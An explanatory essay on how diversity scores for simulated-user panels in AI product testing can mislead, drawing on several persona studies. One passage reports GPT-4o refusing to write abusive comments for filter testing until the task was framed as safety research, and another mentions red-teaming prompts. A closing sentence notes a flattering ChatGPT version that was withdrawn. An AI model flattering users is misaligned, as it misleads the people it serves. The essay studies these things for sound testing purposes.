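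Persona Generators includes both a diversity score and a comparison with real people, and the evolved generator's lead looks smaller in the comparison. With 100 personas, the generator covered 90 per cent more of the questionnaire space than Nemotron's census-based personas did (0.59 against 0.31). It covered 22 per cent more of the distribution of real people's Big Five answers (62.9 per cent of the distribution against 51.5 per cent). A version of the starting generator that Claude Opus 4.6 had revised to increase diversity covered 54.1 per cent of that distribution. The two kinds of coverage are defined differently, so the leads are only roughly comparable.

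### One distant user

Suppose four simulated users sit at the corners of a square one unit wide, with patience on one axis and technical knowledge on the other. Their convex hull is the square, with an area of 1. A fifth user at (3, 0.5) adds a triangle with a base of 1 and a height of 2, which doubles the hull's area. The average distance to the centroid also rises, from 0.71 to 1.05, although the original four users haven't moved.

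Users inside the square have no effect on the hull. A tester could add a hundred, each with a different problem, and the area would still be 1.

Ataei and colleagues acknowledge that hull volume and distance to centroid are both sensitive to outliers. An outlier could be a plausible but unusual user, such as an aid worker who lives in a tent for months, or a persona that makes no sense, and the score goes up either way. One simple check is to leave out each user in turn and recalculate. If the score drops sharply without one user, the tester should read that persona before deciding the whole panel is varied.

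### A shift that every user shares

Suppose three real customers would score 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale of rudeness, and a model plays each of them one point too politely. The simulated customers score 1, 2 and 3. The distances between them stay the same because the shift *b* cancels out: (*x* + *b*) − (*y* + *b*) = *x* − *y*. The size of the hull doesn't change either, nor do distances to the centroid, because the centroid shifts by the same amount. Elicitron's scores would therefore be the same for any uniform shift in politeness.

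Scores that use a fixed reference space can detect the shift. If each user covers everything within one point, the customers at 2, 3 and 4 cover the whole scale from 1 to 5, while those at 1, 2 and 3 cover only three quarters of it and miss the rude end. The coverage score in Persona Generators works this way.

A wide spread of questionnaire scores helps only if the scores match how the simulated users behave. A simulated customer may strongly agree with "I lose my temper when service is slow" and then write courteous messages to a slow chatbot. This customer would still score at the rude end of the scale, and coverage would look complete. A tester needs to measure rudeness in the conversations themselves, preferably by comparing them to real customers' conversations.

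Zhou and colleagues did this with a simple formula. If *M* is the simulated figure for some habit and *H* is the human figure, the score is

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

A score of 100 means a perfect match with people. GPT-4o scores about 46 for its use of polite phrases, which appear in about half of its messages and 15 per cent of people's. It scores about 7 for messages of three words or fewer, which make up 1 per cent of its messages and 29 per cent of people's.

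This formula has the opposite weakness to a diversity score. It compares overall rates, so a panel in which every customer behaved exactly like the average person would score 100. A tester needs one measure of whether the panel's average behavior matches that of real people and another of how much the simulated customers differ from one another.

Training a model to simulate users or behave like people doesn't seem to fix the shift. Four such models tested by Zhou and colleagues scored between 30 and 38 out of 100 for communication style, while separate groups of people scored 87 when compared with one another. Several general-purpose models scored higher than the four trained models, including one at 61.

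### New words for the same behaviour

Many diversity scores are calculated from text, which can vary while the behaviour behind it stays the same. Paglieri and colleagues warn that scores based on embeddings struggle to separate differences in meaning from differences in style or from incoherence. In EmoAgent, a "dialog manager" introduced new topics and steered the conversation away from repetition. This probably made the conversations more natural, but it would also raise a text-based score without making the three simulated patients any less alike.

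*Beyond Static Benchmarks* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how hard these scores are to interpret. In the study, language models wrote harmful comments for Reddit threads, to test the filters that websites use to detect such comments. The models wrote both with and without personas. Each persona combined a profile, such as a toy collector who loves 1990s pop culture, with a way of causing harm. This was a trolling strategy in some tests and a category of abuse, such as hate speech, in others. GPT-4o then sorted the comments into categories of harm.

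Lee and colleagues measured the spread of comments across categories using Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of comments in each category. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy, which is easier to interpret. The table shows this number for the abusive comments, which GPT-4o sorted into six categories.

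| Model | Requests refused | Distinct words, without → with personas | Equivalent categories, without → with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 8% | 2,113 → 3,147 | 3.3 → 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 2,057 → 3,406 | 2.4 → 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 152 → 2,152 | 1.2 → 3.6 |

With personas, DeepSeek's vocabulary grew by half, but the comments covered hardly any more kinds of harm. A tester who measured only vocabulary would have thought the personas helped a good deal.

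Part of GPT-4o's large improvement with personas came from refusing fewer requests. It refused every request for abusive comments until the researchers added a prompt describing the task as academic research on online safety, and even then it refused 44 per cent. Lee and colleagues describe the version without personas as prone to refusal and low in diversity. Personas made GPT-4o write the comments more often, which is useful for testing a filter but isn't the same as being able to come up with more kinds of harm. Across the three models, those more prone to refusal gained more categories, but three models are too few to prove much.

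One score, the type–token ratio (distinct words divided by total words), even moved the wrong way. GPT-4o scored 0.367 without personas and 0.056 with them, so by this measure the refusal-prone version was far more varied. If the ratio covers the whole set, the 152 distinct words produced without personas came from only about 400 words of text, compared with about 38,000 words with personas. The ratio falls as the amount of text grows, as it did with the rambling personas in Nakano and colleagues' study.

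The trolling comments are better evidence that personas add variety, because refusals were less of a problem there. GPT-4o's equivalent number of categories rose from 5.6 to 6.8 out of ten, and the other two models' numbers also rose. But each persona came with one of six trolling strategies, so some of this variety was built in. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of strategies may miss new ones. A new kind of harm would probably have ended up under "miscellaneous".

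In their 2025 red-teaming study, Deng and colleagues tried to measure more than variety in wording. For each successful attack, they found the most similar failed attack and subtracted its embedding from that of the successful one. The difference should represent whatever made the attack work, and their score is the average distance between these differences. The historical revisionist's prompts had a lower wording score than the baseline (0.51 against 0.61) but a slightly higher score on this measure (0.96 against 0.92). So prompts that share many words may still succeed for different reasons. However, the score also rises if the nearest failed prompts happen to be further away, and it still doesn't count kinds of harm.

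### How many simulated users it takes

If each simulated user independently has a chance *p* of triggering a failure, the chance that a panel of *n* users finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of users who trigger the failure | Found by 25 users | Found by 1,500 users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 4.9% | 95% |
| 1 in 25 | 64% | Almost 100% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

A tester who suspects which type of user matters can therefore save a lot of money by oversampling. Raising that type's share from 1 in 500 users to 1 in 25 gives a panel of 25 a better-than-even chance of finding the failure. Without oversampling, a panel would need about 500 users for the same chance.

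The formula also shows why variety matters. Suppose a panel of 1,500 consists of 25 distinct users and 59 near-copies of each. If the copies behave like their originals, the panel is no more likely to find the failure than the 25 users alone, so its chance is 4.9 per cent rather than 95 per cent. A good diversity score would reveal the copies.

Oversampling works only if the model plays the type convincingly and the judge notices the result. Suppose 1 in 25 personas fits the description, but the model plays that type convincingly only 1 time in 10, and the judge catches half of the failures. The chance of finding the failure with any one user is then 1/25 × 1/10 × 1/2, or 1 in 500, the same as without oversampling. A test with 25 simulated users would still have only a 4.9 per cent chance of finding it.

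Adding more simulated users will not reveal a failure if the model never produces the behaviour that triggers it. The simulated office workers at Adobe Research, for example, never misunderstood how a proposed product worked. If one real user in ten finds a screen confusing, a group of 25 real users has a 93 per cent chance of including at least one who does, but simulated users who are never confused would not reveal the problem however many there were.

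### Estimating the kinds not yet seen

Testers can estimate how many new kinds of failure a simulation still has to offer. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a kind not seen before:

chance of a new kind ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

Here *N* is the number of failures so far, and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. This works because a failure picked at random has an *N*₁/*N* chance of being the only one of its kind, in which case it would have been new to someone who had seen only the others.

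Suppose a panel of simulated customers produces 60 failures in a shopping assistant. In 30 of them the assistant does not state the refund, in 18 it exchanges the wrong item, and two other kinds of failure occur 6 and 3 times. The remaining three failures are each of a different kind, seen only once. Dividing these three by the total of 60 gives an estimated chance of about 5 per cent that the next failure will be of a new kind.

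The estimate covers only failures that the simulation can produce. Suppose the assistant also charges customers who leave halfway through an order, but no simulated customer leaves early. After 600 failures, every kind that the simulation can produce may well have occurred more than once. The estimate would then be zero, even though real customers will still be charged for orders they abandoned.

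The estimate also depends on how finely the tester sorts the failures. It is 100 per cent if every failure gets its own category and close to zero if they all go into one. It applies to the mix of users on the panel rather than to the public, and it is less reliable when the model writes each persona with the earlier ones in its context, because those users aren't independent. Still, the estimate can help the tester decide when to stop, since a value near zero suggests switching from adding similar users to trying a different model, different circumstances or real people.

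### People and simulated people on the same design tasks

Researchers can measure how much human variety a simulated group loses by giving it the same tasks as a group of real people. Choi, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this in *FocusGen* with five design tasks. They recruited 40 human participants and selected 24 simulated ones, each with census-based demographics and an invented life story. Some human participants described their most important preferences in answer to one open question, while others answered a set of specific questions. The simulated participants, all played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, did both. An image model then turned the preferences into designs.

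Choi and colleagues measured variety as the average distance between the images' embeddings. They also ran the system with a generic assistant, prompted to "think outside the box", instead of personas. These are the results for the open question.

| Task | Generic assistant | Simulated people | Real people | Simulated as a share of real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App interface | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 85% |
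| Packaging | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 92% |
| Logo | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 48% |
| Interior | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 56% |
| Food | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 67% |

Personas raised variety on every task, by 58 per cent on average. Twenty people who compared sets of images side by side also tended to find the persona designs more varied. But the simulated group had only about half the human variety on logos and interiors, and two thirds on food, though Choi and colleagues describe the gap as roughly a factor of two on all three. On average, personas closed a little under half of the gap between the generic assistant and people.

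Choi and colleagues suggest that the gap was small where conventions are strong, as with app screens, and large where personal taste matters most. They also note that one model played the whole group, and they suggest trying several. Different models shared much of their error in the survey simulations, so mixing them would probably close only part of the gap. If the same pattern holds for product testing, a simulated panel could look almost as varied as real customers on routine requests but much less varied on personal ones, such as what to eat.

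The open question also produced more variety than the specific ones, by 30 per cent among real people and 27 per cent among simulated users. Elicitron asked nearly all its questions about preselected aspects of a tent, which may have narrowed the answers. This evidence is fairly weak because the two groups of real people were small and the formats differed in more than one way.

More variety in the images doesn't always mean more insight into an audience. When two designers working on a mascot for a beauty fair changed the gender of their simulated group, robots appeared among the designs for the first time, which delighted them. Choi and colleagues warn that the robots may reflect a stereotype in the model instead of anyone's real taste, and that a surprising stereotype is easy to mistake for a discovery. A diversity score would go up whether the robots came from a stereotype or from real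 taste.

### Whose variety a score describes

A diversity score also means little unless the tester knows which people the panel is meant to cover. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2023 and April 2025, that used personas with language models. Only 22 (35 per cent) discussed whether their personas were representative. The most common target, in 27 studies, was an undefined "general population". In addition, 38 studies used interactions that real users would be unlikely to have, for example because the researchers inserted a person's political views directly into the prompt.

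Batzner and colleagues warn that a single diversity score for a dataset can leave out the task and the target population. For example, researchers mentioned gender in 25 studies but disability in only 5. A set of personas could vary widely in gender, age and politics yet include nobody who uses a screen reader, which would be a serious gap for a company testing a shopping website.

The 35 per cent figure is only limited evidence against testing with simulated users. Most of the studies were about other things, such as personalising a chatbot's answers, and the search covered only papers at major conferences with "persona" in the title or abstract. A tester who wants support coverage also doesn't need a representative panel. But that tester still has to say which kinds of people the panel should include, and about a third of the studies in the review reused an existing set of personas without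 changes.

### Counting failures instead of distances

A more direct test would give the same product to two panels of equal size, one more varied than the other. People who don't know which panel a conversation came from would decide whether each apparent failure is real, then group the real ones by kind. Suppose the less varied panel produces 40 confirmed failures of 4 kinds, and the more varied one produces 15 of 9 kinds. The first panel has the higher failure rate, but developers learn more from the second because it reveals more kinds of failure. Researchers should build several panels by each method, because a single panel might do well by luck.

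Human confirmation matters because automatic scoring can be badly wrong, as Zhou and colleagues' study showed through people's ratings of the agent. Sorting failures into kinds also takes judgement, so the people doing it should agree on rules beforehand and check how often their answers match.

A confirmed failure may still never happen to a real customer, so the company should later compare its list with complaints and conversation logs. Suppose the simulation found 12 kinds of failure before launch, and customers later run into 10 kinds, including 4 of those 12. The simulation then found 40 per cent of the kinds of failure seen in use. The 6 it missed are worth studying one by one to find out whether the panel lacked the right persona, the model played it badly or the judge overlooked the failure.

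The 8 kinds that appeared only in the simulation are harder to interpret. The company may have fixed some of them before launch, and others may be too rare to have come up yet. Customers also don't report problems they haven't noticed.

Running the simulation on an old version of the product avoids some of these difficulties, because the company already knows what went wrong with it. The testers would have to write the personas without using that knowledge, and the training data of the model simulating the users should not cover the failures. Any recent model's training data probably covers the flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, which would otherwise be an ideal test case.
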